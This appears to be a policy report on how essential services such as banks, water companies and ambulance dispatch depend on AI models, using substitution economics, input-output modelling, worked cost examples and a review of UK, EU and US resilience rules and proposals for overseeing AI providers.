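Baqaee and Farhi explain that the theorem is only an approximation, which works best for small changes. When an input becomes scarce and users can't easily replace it, its price rises so much that its share of spending grows. Each further loss then does more harm than the last. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, allowing for this effect raises the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

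### A worked example with AI at 1% of costs

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily users can replace an input. It is the percentage by which users reduce that input, relative to other inputs, when its relative price rises by 1%. Users can switch easily when the elasticity is 2 but hardly at all when it is 0.2. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

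Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a standard formula to estimate the effect of losing an input. If output is 1 before the loss, then afterwards it is:

Y = [a × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here, *a* is AI's share of costs before the loss, *g* is the fraction of AI that remains, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = g^a. All other inputs, including workers and machines, stay fixed.

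Suppose AI accounts for 1% of costs and 90% of it disappears. With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents are −1. The bracket comes to 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 = 1.09, so output falls to 1/1.09, or about 92% of normal. The same calculation for other cases gives these falls in output:

| Elasticity | 20% of AI lost | 50% of AI lost | 90% of AI lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
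| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 68% |

The elasticity hardly matters when a fifth of AI disappears, but when nine-tenths disappears, the damage ranges from mild to catastrophic depending on it, even though AI's share of costs is the same in every case.

The 68% is not a forecast, because the formula treats the whole economy as one producer and nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for AI. The formula may overstate the loss by holding other inputs fixed, since people can work overtime and firms can hire. It may also understate the loss by assuming that the remaining AI goes where it is most useful, when in a real outage it goes to whoever gets through.

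Some evidence indicates that the elasticity could be low. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies that found short-run elasticities between industries' inputs well below 1, and sometimes close to zero. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers and found that successive AI tools together raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Other steps, many of which people still do, apparently limited the growth in releases. This suggests that AI and human work complement each other more than they replace each other.

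However, the loss from removing AI isn't simply equal to the gain from adopting it, especially while people still remember the old method, as Italian programmers did during the 2023 ChatGPT ban.

The elasticity also depends on how much fails at once. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry tend to be good substitutes for each other, while whole industries are not. Losing one AI provider might therefore do little harm if its rivals have spare capacity, even if losing all of them would be disastrous.

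### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 tested these ideas. Russia had supplied about 55% of the country's gas. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the entire economy, and studies funded by unions and business groups predicted losses of 6% to 12% of output. Moll and colleagues had predicted 1% to 3%.

Russia stopped all gas flowing through the main pipeline at the end of August. Germany found other suppliers and reduced its gas use by about 20%. Its economy shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of the year and then stagnated. Production of chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industry as a whole was barely affected. Firms could import products that take a lot of gas to make, such as ammonia, so the shortage didn't spread to the factories that needed them.

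Even a very low elasticity of substitution greatly reduces the output lost in a 20% shortage. For an input worth 1% of costs, Moll and colleagues calculate that output falls by 20% if the elasticity is zero, but by only 2.7% if it is 0.05.

This is good evidence against assuming that losing AI would bring down everything that uses it. But Germany had to manage with a fifth less gas, while an outage can cut off an AI provider's entire service within minutes. Substitution also gets easier with time. A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German firm did it given enough time.

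Such predictions also assume that governments preserve price signals and incentives, as Hassan (2023) points out in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*. Expensive gas gave Germans a reason to save it. Most AI customers would pay the same rate during an outage, so an advertising agency would have no reason to leave the remaining capacity to a hospital. The German case is therefore a better guide to losing AI gradually over a year than to losing it in one morning.

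### How a loss spreads between sectors

The formula for a single producer can't show how a failure in one sector reaches another. The inoperability input–output model can. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* adapted it from Wassily Leontief's model of how industries supply one another. Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, write it as:

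q = A\*q + c\*

Here q lists the share of normal output that each sector fails to deliver, from 0 to 1. A\* is a grid of numbers for how much each sector loses if another fails completely. In the version by Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio (2025), in *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems*, the last term is the loss that the original event causes directly. (Barker and Santos use it for a fall in demand, which suits travellers avoiding aeroplanes better than it suits a broken computer system.)

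Take an invented case in which AI services fail completely. Software operations, the work of keeping other organisations' programs running, lose 30% of their output as a result. Payments lose 10% directly because they use AI themselves. They would also lose 50% if software operations failed completely, so their total loss is:

0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, or 25%

A planner who looked only at the payment companies' own use of AI would have expected a 10% loss. Removing that use would reduce the loss to 15%, as would better fallbacks in software operations if they cut that sector's loss from 30% to 10%. The payment companies might never have thought to ask for those fallbacks.

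The basic equation leaves out stocks, which can delay a loss. Barker and Santos add them. They treat electricity as impossible to store, but count backup generators as a kind of stock for it. Most AI answers can't be stored either, because they depend on the question, but a bank could keep yesterday's list of suspicious cards.

The equation also leaves out time. A dynamic version moves each sector a fixed fraction of the remaining way to its final loss at every step. If payments move a quarter of the remaining way each hour, and software operations have already lost their 30%, payments lose about 6% in the first hour and 17% by the fourth. But the same fraction sets the speed of recovery, so a sector that fails quickly in the model also recovers quickly. In the AWS fault of October 2025, by contrast, the database's addresses vanished in moments and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

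The grid also leaves out adaptation. Its numbers stay fixed, so losing half of AI always does half as much harm as losing all of it. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues let the numbers change with the severity of the failure. They give the example of a telephone network that can use backup power when the electricity supply is slightly disrupted but may stop altogether in a blackout. They also cite research in which sectors grew more dependent on each other as a disruption went on, though people could reduce that dependence by finding workarounds.

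Planners who take the model's numbers from records of what industries buy from each other would again be treating spending as a measure of dependence. The failure of an AI service that makes up 1% of a bank's purchases would seem to have almost no effect. Drills and past outages are better sources, but even with them, the model is more useful for finding indirect dependencies than for predicting the size of a loss.

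### Customer service chat

The figures in this case and the next two are assumptions. Suppose all large banks use the same AI model to answer customers. At one bank it handles 10,000 queries a day, of which 500 are urgent, such as reports of stolen cards. The bank's remaining staff can answer 2,000 a day.

If the model fails, customers who want to change their address have to wait. Those with stolen cards can still get help, as long as their bank has a separate phone line for them. In that case, the dependence is not critical, even though many banks lose the model at the same time, because the service stays above its safe minimum.

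If the bank had only enough staff for 200 urgent calls a day, 300 customers would be unable to block a card. Across 20 such banks, that would be 6,000 people a day, most of whom could expect a refund. This would be a serious failure by the banks, but probably not a national emergency. The same shortfall on medical advice lines would be much closer to one, because some of the 6,000 callers might be having a heart attack.

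### Bank fraud screening

Suppose a bank handles £100 million of card payments a day, of which £300,000 is attempted fraud. Its AI model blocks £250,000 of the fraud, while its older rules would block £150,000. If the model fails and the bank switches to the rules, it loses an extra £100,000 a day and most customers notice nothing. The bank has a substitute, so its dependence on the model does not meet the second condition.

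A bank that has scrapped its rules could approve every payment, which would cost an extra £250,000 a day at first. But criminals would notice, and if they increased their attempts tenfold, the bank would lose £3 million a day, or 3% of the value of all its payments, and would soon have to refuse cards. Accepting the losses may therefore work as a substitute for only a few days.

Now suppose that the banks that issue 60% of the country's cards have lost the same model and scrapped their rules. If they refuse every payment they can't score, millions of people will have trouble buying food, and all four conditions will hold.

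Banks could prevent this fairly cheaply by continuing to approve shop purchases made with a chip and PIN and refusing only riskier online payments. Whether fraud screening is critical therefore depends less on how good the AI model is than on whether banks have kept some other way to decide which payments to approve.

### Security repair at utilities

Suppose 200 water companies rent the same AI tool to test and install security patches, and its provider withdraws it. Water keeps flowing, but attacks become more likely to succeed. The first condition therefore has to cover risk as well as immediate failure. It holds if the chance of falling below the safe minimum rises above a level the regulator set in advance.

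If each week without the tool adds half a percentage point to the chance that attackers will stop a given company's supply for more than a day, that chance is 2% after four weeks. On average, attackers would then stop the supply of four of the 200 companies. Neighbouring companies and water tankers could probably cope with four scattered failures.

However, the companies may all have the same unpatched flaw. A one-in-25 chance that attackers stop 100 companies at once also gives an average of four stopped companies, but there would be far too few tankers if it happened. For security repair, regulators need to know how many companies share a flaw as well as how many share the AI tool.

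Without the tool, engineers could install the most urgent patches by hand, or the companies could disconnect pump controls from outside networks and send people to operate them. The companies might also have several weeks to find another tool, much longer than a bank has to restore payments. Dependence is therefore probably not critical yet at companies that still have enough engineers. It could become critical if the number of patches keeps growing while companies cut engineers, or if companies build pumping stations that nobody can run on site.

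*SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, recommends exercises in which staff operate a degraded system. A water company, for example, could disconnect its pump controls for a weekend to find out whether its manual fallback works.

### An error limit as well as a time limit

Being able to tolerate an outage is not enough if a model can degrade without anyone noticing. Shelby gives the example of a model that decides who gets credit. As the firm takes on a new type of customer, the model keeps scoring applications on time, but its scores become less and less accurate for the new applicants.

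Organisations therefore also need an error limit, the error rate at which they treat the model as having failed. They can derive it from the harm they would accept in an outage. If the bank in the fraud example had no rules and could bear two days of approving everything, it could bear about £500,000 in extra losses. If the model kept running but started to miss £100,000 of fraud a day instead of £50,000, the extra losses would reach £500,000 after ten days.

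The time needed to notice a failure has to count towards the tolerable outage. If the bank discovers the problem only when customers dispute their payments three weeks later, it has exceeded its limit, even if its fallback can start in a minute.

Shelby suggests testing models on cases with known answers and monitoring whether the incoming cases have changed. This is harder when a firm rents a model, because the firm can't see inside it. In some work, nobody learns the right answer even afterwards. For example, an ambulance service may never find out whether another vehicle would have arrived sooner, so it could ask experienced dispatchers to review a sample of the model's choices each day.

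If the error limit is very strict, ordinary variation will trigger false alarms, and staff may start to ignore them. But an organisation that doesn't measure errors at all can't show that its fallback would start in time.

### Applying the test without good data

A reasonable objection to the test is that much of the data it needs doesn't exist. Nobody has a reliable elasticity for AI or a measured table of how sectors depend on it, and no public register lists which services have a working substitute.

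The four conditions don't require an elasticity, though, and rough figures are often enough. If a service can be down for four hours and a replacement takes three months, both estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the answer. Precise data matters only in close cases, such as when the service can be down for two days and the fallback takes one to three days.

Organisations can also collect evidence by turning the model off. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports a study in which office workers kept diaries during four days without language models and were then interviewed. The four days exposed gaps in how they worked. An essential service shouldn't start with a trial that long, but it could try an hour on a quiet afternoon and then extend it.

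A drill is better evidence than a written plan. Shelby argues that a fallback without staff and practice is fictional, even if the firm's register lists it. But drills at single organisations can't show whether the third condition is met, because 40 banks could each pass by switching to the same second provider. A regulator would have to combine the banks' answers. Those answers would be incomplete if suppliers didn't disclose which models and clouds they used, and this is the most serious gap in the data.

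### Noticing before the threshold

A country would also probably cross any threshold before anyone noticed. Phone companies came to rely on GPS gradually as they bought cheap receivers, and no single purchase made the network dependent. An annual survey of AI use could miss the same process, because dependence can grow even when use stays constant, if substitutes disappear.

Regulators should therefore track the substitutes and set the alarm early enough to rebuild them. The benefits office in the earlier example needs 12 people to read 3,000 urgent letters a day. If it loses one trained reader a month and needs two months to replace one, the alarm should come at 14 readers, because an alarm at 12 would come two months too late.

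Early signs of growing dependence include:

- An organisation deletes the older program, or keeps it but stops updating it.
- Fewer staff have done the work without AI in the past three months.
- Drills without the model take longer or leave more work unfinished than they did a year ago.
- The daily workload grows beyond what the remaining staff could handle.
- Outages of the same length cause larger backlogs.
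- More organisations name the same provider as their backup.

The missing program and the shrinking staff are probably the most useful signs because they appear before anything fails. Larger backlogs are more direct evidence, but they appear only after an outage has hurt someone.

A weak response to higher prices can also be a warning sign. If all AI providers raised their prices by 50% and hospitals used only 5% less AI, the elasticity would be roughly 0.13, lower than any in the worked example. But hospitals might keep paying because AI is still cheap rather than because they have no alternative. A price rise at a single provider would be even less informative, because customers who left might have moved to a rival.

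## Duties on organisations that use AI in essential services

An organisation that uses AI largely controls how much it depends on the technology. It decides whether to keep the software that the AI replaced, how many people to retain who can do the work without AI, and how often they practise. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU already have rules about such choices, written for technology in general but also covering AI models.

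### How the financial rules work

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, assumes that disruptions will happen from time to time. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2021) explains how firms should prepare for them, in what amounts to five steps:

1. Identify the important business services. These are services to outside customers whose disruption could threaten the firm itself, insurance policyholders or the country's financial stability. Card payments could qualify, but payroll could not, because its users are inside the firm.
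2. Set an impact tolerance for each service. It must include a length of time and can include other measures. A bank might decide that card payments must not stay below 80% of normal volume for more than six hours.
3. Map the people, processes, technology, buildings and information that each service needs, including those that suppliers provide. The map for card payments should show the fraud model and the cloud it runs on.
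4. Test whether the service would stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios.
5. Fix the gaps.

Firms should set the tolerance regardless of how likely a disruption is, so a bank can't relax it just because its AI provider rarely fails. The tolerance also has to hold at busy times, such as the last Saturday before Christmas. Boards must approve the services, the tolerances and a written self-assessment. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show they could stay within their tolerances.

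Using a supplier doesn't reduce these duties. If an AI provider's outage pushes a bank past its tolerance for disruption, the bank is still responsible. For its most important outsourcing contracts, the PRA expects the bank to have an exit plan, and both the bank and the supplier to test their contingency plans.

DORA, the EU's equivalent, has applied since January 2025. All but the smallest financial firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. They also need an exit plan for each outside technology service that supports such a function. The plan must cover a decline in the supplier's quality as well as its failure, and identify alternatives. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as technology under DORA, so a bank that rents a fraud model needs an exit plan for it.

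The British rules give firms a lot of discretion. A tolerance applies to each disruption separately, so a service could have frequent short outages and never exceed it. Firms also choose their own test scenarios. The PRA suggests drawing on past incidents, including those in other sectors. The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 are a good reason to test the loss of two AI providers at once. The PRA also accepts that rapid technological change may explain why a firm can't yet stay within a tolerance, but that would be a weak justification for a bank that removed its old fraud rules before it had another fallback.

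### A trustworthy system can still leave a service without a fallback

Most rules written specifically for AI are about whether a system is accurate, fair, well documented and under human control. Shelby contrasts these with resilience rules, which are about whether a service can continue without the system.

A company may do most of what a trustworthiness rule requires and still be unable to operate without its AI system. Suppose a water company uses a model to set chlorine doses. The model is accurate, its paperwork is complete, and an engineer can switch it off at any time. If nobody at the plant remembers how to set the dose by hand, switching off the model also stops the water supply.

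The EU AI Act contains the main trustworthiness rules for infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, explain that the Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. People must be able to oversee such a system and must have the training and authority to do so. This oversight helps a service keep running without the AI only if the overseers can do the AI's work themselves, in addition to stopping it.

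Some jobs are impossible for a person to take over. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on an electricity grid within milliseconds. The fallback there has to be another automatic system, such as a simple controller with fixed limits.

EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's main duties for these uses until December 2027. Shelby warns financial firms not to delay their resilience work to match the Act's timetable, because the resilience rules already apply.

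### Shelby's AI Resilience Framework

Shelby's framework, from July 2026, would add AI to the resilience work that financial firms already do. A firm would first list every AI component behind each important service, including models hidden inside products it buys and any that a team has built into its work without telling whoever keeps the register.

In the second step, the firm places each component on a grid according to how critical it is and how easily something else could do its work. The position on the grid determines how much effort the firm should spend:

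| Tier | Component | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly critical, no workable fallback | Inform the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | Highly critical, but another model, people or simpler software could take over | Set limits for running without it and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Less critical, no workable fallback | Contain it and watch for critical services starting to use it |
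| 4 | Less critical, easy to replace | Ordinary monitoring |

The third step is to add an error limit, as described earlier, to each time limit. The PRA regards a service that keeps running with "insufficient integrity" as outside its tolerance, and expects firms to test for this. A bank whose fraud model promptly approves stolen cards might therefore already be in breach. Shelby argues that the resilience rules were built to detect outages and will miss a model that degrades silently, which seems too harsh on the British rules. But the PRA may have been thinking mainly of corrupted data, and it doesn't explain how to measure a model's errors. Shelby's proposal fills that gap by having firms check answers regularly and start the fallback when accuracy drops below a set level.

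The fourth step is to staff and practise the fallbacks. If a drill shows that people can no longer do the work of a Tier 2 component, that component moves to Tier 1. The fifth step is to add up everything that depends on the same AI provider.

One of Shelby's examples shows why the fifth step matters. In it, a single provider supports a firm's customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm is a bank whose assistant answers 6,000 queries a day and whose document software reads 800 applications a day. A person can answer 60 queries or read 20 applications a day, so the bank would need 100 people to replace the assistant and 40 to replace the document software. But the bank has only 110 people trained to do both jobs.

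Each fallback passes its own drill, so neither use looks worse than Tier 2. But when the provider fails, the bank needs 140 people to run both fallbacks and is 30 short. It could assign 100 people to the queries and leave ten on applications, who could read 200 a day. After five working days, 3,000 applications would be waiting. The bank might accept that, but it should decide before the outage. It could also follow Shelby's advice and reach the model through a gateway, which would make switching providers easier.

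The framework is a proposal, and Shelby reports no results from firms that have tried it. The framework has no numerical boundary between "highly critical" and "less critical", so two analysts could put the same model in different tiers. Shelby suggests scoring the time and effort needed to replace a model. In a useful trial, several firms would sort their models into tiers, switch some off, and see whether the tiers predicted which services struggled.

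### What authorities advise outside finance

Outside finance, the closest thing to a duty to run without AI is advice about surviving cyberattacks during a conflict. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre was the first to publish such advice. Its *CI Fortify* (2025) advises operators to prepare to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping critical services going. It also advises being able to rebuild those systems quickly if an attacker damages them.

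CISA launched an American version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency tells operators to assume that telecoms, internet and suppliers will be unreliable in a conflict, and to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months". Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) breaks the isolation plan into steps. An operator first decides which customers can't lose service and the minimum they need. It then works out which equipment can deliver that in isolation and updates its continuity plans. For recovery, it backs up important settings and practises replacing equipment and working by hand.

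CI Fortify isn't specifically about AI, but isolation would cut off any model a company rents over the network. People would have to take over most of the automated work that crosses the boundary. A model on the company's own machines could keep running if those machines were inside the isolated network.

CISA (2026) and its Australian counterpart announced further joint guidance in July. ASD's ACSC (2026) illustrates it with a fictional electricity company that disconnects in five stages, starting with remote workers' access and ending with complete isolation. Operators should periodically test the isolation of all their vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency. The same applies to AI drills, since the bank in the example above would discover its staff shortage only by switching off all the provider's models together. The guidance also warns that isolated systems can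 fall behind on security patches. It acknowledges that the work takes time and money but gives no figures.

The most direct official advice on AI dependence is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by nine agencies from seven countries in December 2025. It warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and says that every process that uses AI should be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. Before buying equipment, operators should ask whether it works without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud and under what conditions they can turn off its AI features. The agencies say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial control.

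In May 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on the most advanced AI models, mainly about attackers who use AI. It advises firms to find and fix security flaws faster, with automation where appropriate, and to consider AI-enabled defences. It doesn't cover what firms should do if they lose those defences. A bank that follows the advice may become more dependent on AI, and would have to rely on the general resilience rules to plan for losing it.

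| Rules or advice | Binding? | Relevance to losing a model |
|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Yes | Important services must stay within their tolerances |
| DORA | Yes | Yearly tests and exit plans |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, with the main duties due in December 2027 | People must be able to oversee the system |
| CI Fortify | No | Run in isolation for weeks or months |
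| Guidance on AI in industrial control, December 2025 | No | Return to older automation or manual control |
| UK joint statement, May 2026 | Adds no new expectations | Mainly about AI-enabled attacks |

Voluntary advice can still have legal effects. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects CI Fortify to be hard to ignore after an incident, when insurers, regulators or courts ask whether a company prepared properly. The firm sells advice on this subject, but its prediction is plausible. For now, an American water company can ignore all of CI Fortify without breaking a rule, while a British bank that can't keep disruption to payments within its tolerance may face action from its regulator.

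### What the practical duties cost

A fallback has to start within the longest outage the service can tolerate and then last until a replacement arrives. For the ambulance services in the earlier example, that means starting within four hours and lasting three months. The British impact tolerance deals mostly with how soon the fallback starts, and Australia's three months of isolation with how long it lasts, so an organisation could meet either one and fail the other.

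Suppose one of these services pays £50,000 a year for its dispatch model. It needs four dispatchers on duty with the model and six without it. A dispatcher costs £25 an hour and a software developer £500 a day. The table compares the ways it could prepare:

| Duty | Yearly cost | Outage | Silent degradation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra dispatchers always on duty | £438,000 | Covers it | Helps once someone notices | Covers it |
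| Two trained people always on call | £35,000 | Covers it if they arrive within four hours | Helps once someone notices | Covers the first days |
| A four-hour drill every month | £2,400 | Shows whether the fallback starts | May reveal bad answers | Says little about a long loss |
| A second model that handles 2% of calls | £6,000 | Covers it unless both fail | Helps detect it | Covers it unless both go |
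| Staying on a fixed model version | £5,000 | No help | Prevents surprises from new versions | No help |

The on-call figure is based on an allowance of £2 an hour for each person. The second model costs £1,000 in fees and takes ten days of a developer's time, and the fixed version needs ten days of testing before planned upgrades. Reserving enough capacity at the second provider for all calls would cost more.

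Trained people are the most widely useful protection, and they can do other work until they are needed. The service can manage for four hours without the model, which leaves time to call them in. A service that could tolerate an outage of only five minutes would need them in the building.

A long loss of the model is harder to staff. Filling two extra posts day and night takes about ten people, and three months of their work would cost about £108,000. The service would pay this only if it lost the model, but it would have to know in advance where to find ten people who could do the job, and the monthly drill wouldn't show whether they existed.

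Staying on a fixed version is cheap but protects against the fewest failures. It would prevent a sudden change in the format of answers when the provider releases a new version. It wouldn't have protected against the server faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, because those affected existing models. A fixed version can also become less accurate as the work changes, for example when a new housing estate is missing from its maps.

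### Whether idle backups waste money

Many managers will see these costs as waste because the backups do very little in most years. They are right about much of today's AI. A company that uses a model to edit its newsletter needs no backup, and Shelby's lowest tier requires only ordinary monitoring.

On-call staff, drills, a second model and a fixed version would together cost the dispatch service about £48,000 a year, nearly as much as the model itself. The model replaces two posts staffed day and night, which saves £438,000 a year, or £388,000 after its fee. The backups would take about an eighth of that saving. A manager who counts the full £388,000 as profit leaves out part of the cost of using the model safely. If a model's benefits can't cover the cost of a fallback, an essential service probably shouldn't adopt it.

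Small operators have a stronger complaint, because some costs don't shrink with the organisation. Testing a second model takes a developer ten days whether the service handles 600 calls a day or 60. If 60 ambulance services used the same two models and similar software, they could share the testing and pay about £170 each towards the £10,000 of developer time.

Sharing staff is less reliable, because neighbouring services could lend each other dispatchers after a local fire or computer fault, but not if they all lost the same model. They could partly solve this with some using one AI provider and some another, but they would then have to test two main systems.

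Regulators can also ask less of small firms. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2021) describes applying its rules in proportion to the harm a disruption would do to consumers and markets. This is better than exempting firms by size, because a small hospital may be the only one on its island. There is a good case for using public money to fund fallbacks that essential services can't afford, since most of the benefit goes to the public.

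American support for small operators seems to be shrinking. CISA is ending six kinds of free assessment for infrastructure operators because of concerns about workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). Meanwhile, it has been carrying out CI Fortify assessments as part of its talks with about 100 especially important companies, according to Starks. That is a reasonable use of limited staff, but a rural water company is unlikely to be among those chosen.

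A company that provides an essential service can limit its dependence on AI most cheaply before it buys the system. The December 2025 guidance advises operators to check first whether an established technology would meet their needs. If the company still wants AI, it can keep its existing controller in working order and let staff use it one day a month. Rebuilding this fallback would cost far more once the company has scrapped the controller and lost the people who understood it.

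## Duties on AI providers, and whether to designate them

A hospital can train its staff and rent a second model, but it can't stop its AI provider from retiring the model it already uses. Only the provider can give notice of a change, explain an outage, or decide whose requests to answer when capacity is short. Few laws require it to do any of this, and the ones that come closest cover suppliers to banks.

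### What EU supervisors can demand of a designated supplier

DORA lets three EU financial regulators jointly oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, of 18 November 2025, is apparently still the latest. They began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from ESMA, one of the three. Companies they judged critical could then respond in writing before the final decision, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025).

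One of the regulators acts as lead overseer for each supplier. It can examine how the supplier reports incidents, uses subcontractors and secures its systems. It can also demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about $1.4 million a day, or $250 million over six months.

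The recommendations are not binding. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. If it refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is less credible the more banks depend on the service, because a bank with no substitute would suffer the kind of disruption DORA is supposed to prevent.

The 19 designated suppliers include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. None of them mainly develops AI models, but Google makes Gemini, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure. A European bank that uses Claude through AWS therefore has a designated supplier, while a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic does not. In either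 case, Anthropic decides when to retire the model. Companies left off the list may apply to join it, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, so an AI provider could volunteer for oversight.

PayTechLaw expected about 30 supervisors to start this work in 2026, fewer than two for each supplier. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports concern among risk managers that the supervisors' reach outside Europe may also be limited. Some companies on the list are European subsidiaries of American groups. An overseer who examined only the subsidiary could miss a weakness like the one behind the AWS fault of October 2025, which began in Virginia and stopped some Redshift customers in every region from running queries. DORA allows inspections outside the EU only if the supplier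 agrees and the local authorities don't object.

### Britain's financial regime and its cybersecurity bill

Britain's rules for critical third parties have applied since January 2025, but only to suppliers the Treasury designates. A designated supplier must map what its important services depend on, test those services, report serious incidents to regulators, and set the maximum disruption each service can tolerate. It must also plan for the end of a service, including how customers would get their data back and move elsewhere. This duty is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring a plan for a model's withdrawal.

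In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet used its power to designate any providers, and urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The regime puts no duties on an AI provider until the Treasury designates it.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill applies beyond finance. As introduced in November 2025, it would bring larger data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers under Britain's cybersecurity regulations. Organisations covered by the regulations would have to give regulators a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Much of the detail depends on later regulations.

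The bill would also let regulators designate a company as a critical supplier to an essential service if an incident at the company could disrupt that service and significantly affect the economy or daily life. This could cover the company that sells a dispatch model to 60 ambulance services, which neither DORA nor the financial regime would reach. However, the power applies to companies that supply the service directly. If the ambulance services buy their software from a company that rents the model from an AI provider, a regulator could designate the software company but perhaps not the AI provider.

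### The EU AI Act mostly leaves out continuity

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or to "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

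The word "irreversible" excludes most outages. If a model fails for six hours and a water company runs short of treated water until the evening, the disruption is serious but reversible. The provider would have a clearer duty to report an outage of a model used by an ambulance service if a patient died because of it. In either case, any duty is to report what happened, not to keep the service available.

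The Act's high-risk category, whose duties for critical infrastructure start on 2 December 2027, covers only part of this problem because it applies there to AI used as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components, such as systems that monitor water pressure, as protecting equipment or people but "not necessary in order for the system to function". A model that a pumping station can't run without could therefore fall outside the category because the station depends on it.

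Emergency dispatch is high-risk under a separate heading. Providers of such systems will have to make them accurate and robust, and the Act suggests backup plans as one way to do so. But it doesn't set a maximum outage length or a notice period for retiring a model, or require providers to help customers switch to another one.

### Two proposals for an American sector

American bank regulators can examine companies that provide technology services to banks. No federal agency has a similar general role for AI providers that supply hospitals or water companies. Two groups want to start filling this gap by designating a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, but they define it very differently.

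Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its proposal in August 2026. The proposed sector would include all organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. It would have four parts: models and their software, the data centres that run them, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would also include power plants and communication lines built specifically for AI data centres.

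*Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a national security think tank, recommends designating only AI data centres. It recommends a threshold of more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI work, taken from a 2025 executive order on data centre permits. The aim is to concentrate on the largest and most strategic sites, but size is a poor guide to dependence. The dispatch model for 60 ambulance services might run in a data centre below the threshold.

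ARI argues that AI passes CISA's test for a new sector. Many services rely on models from a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything that uses it. AI also has unusual weaknesses, since attackers can corrupt the data used to train a model or steal the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned). ARI contrasts AI with the bioeconomy, which officials rejected as a new sector because its risks "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

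ARI's account of the space decision is less helpful to its case. Officials reportedly thought space was already part of so many sectors that a separate space sector made no sense. ARI replies that space already had regulators, while AI has none equal to its risks. The distinction is fair, but AI is spreading through other sectors in much the same way, and that spread is ARI's main reason for calling it critical.

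Both groups show that government uses AI heavily, but not that it depends on AI. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses in the public sector, in which AI output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects people or national security. This is better evidence of dependence than a survey of how many employees use a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether staff could make those decisions themselves if the AI stopped.

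### What designation would bring

US designation mainly brings support. The Congressional Research Service describes a system of partnerships, information sharing and free security services. According to CyberScoop, the benefits also include help maintaining operations, help after an incident, and current threat intelligence. These could make a provider harder to attack, but they would not entitle a hospital to notice before the provider retired a model.

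Both groups attach one main binding duty to designation, which is incident reporting under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA. That law covers cyber incidents, so it may not apply to an ordinary fault such as the routing error that blocked ChatGPT users in September 2026. Both groups also want the government to set security standards for AI data centres. The American Security Project also proposes a permanent body to coordinate the agencies for water, energy, communications and AI, with compulsory mapping of how these sectors depend on one another. This mapping would help in judging criticality, although it would start with what data centres need rather than who needs the models.

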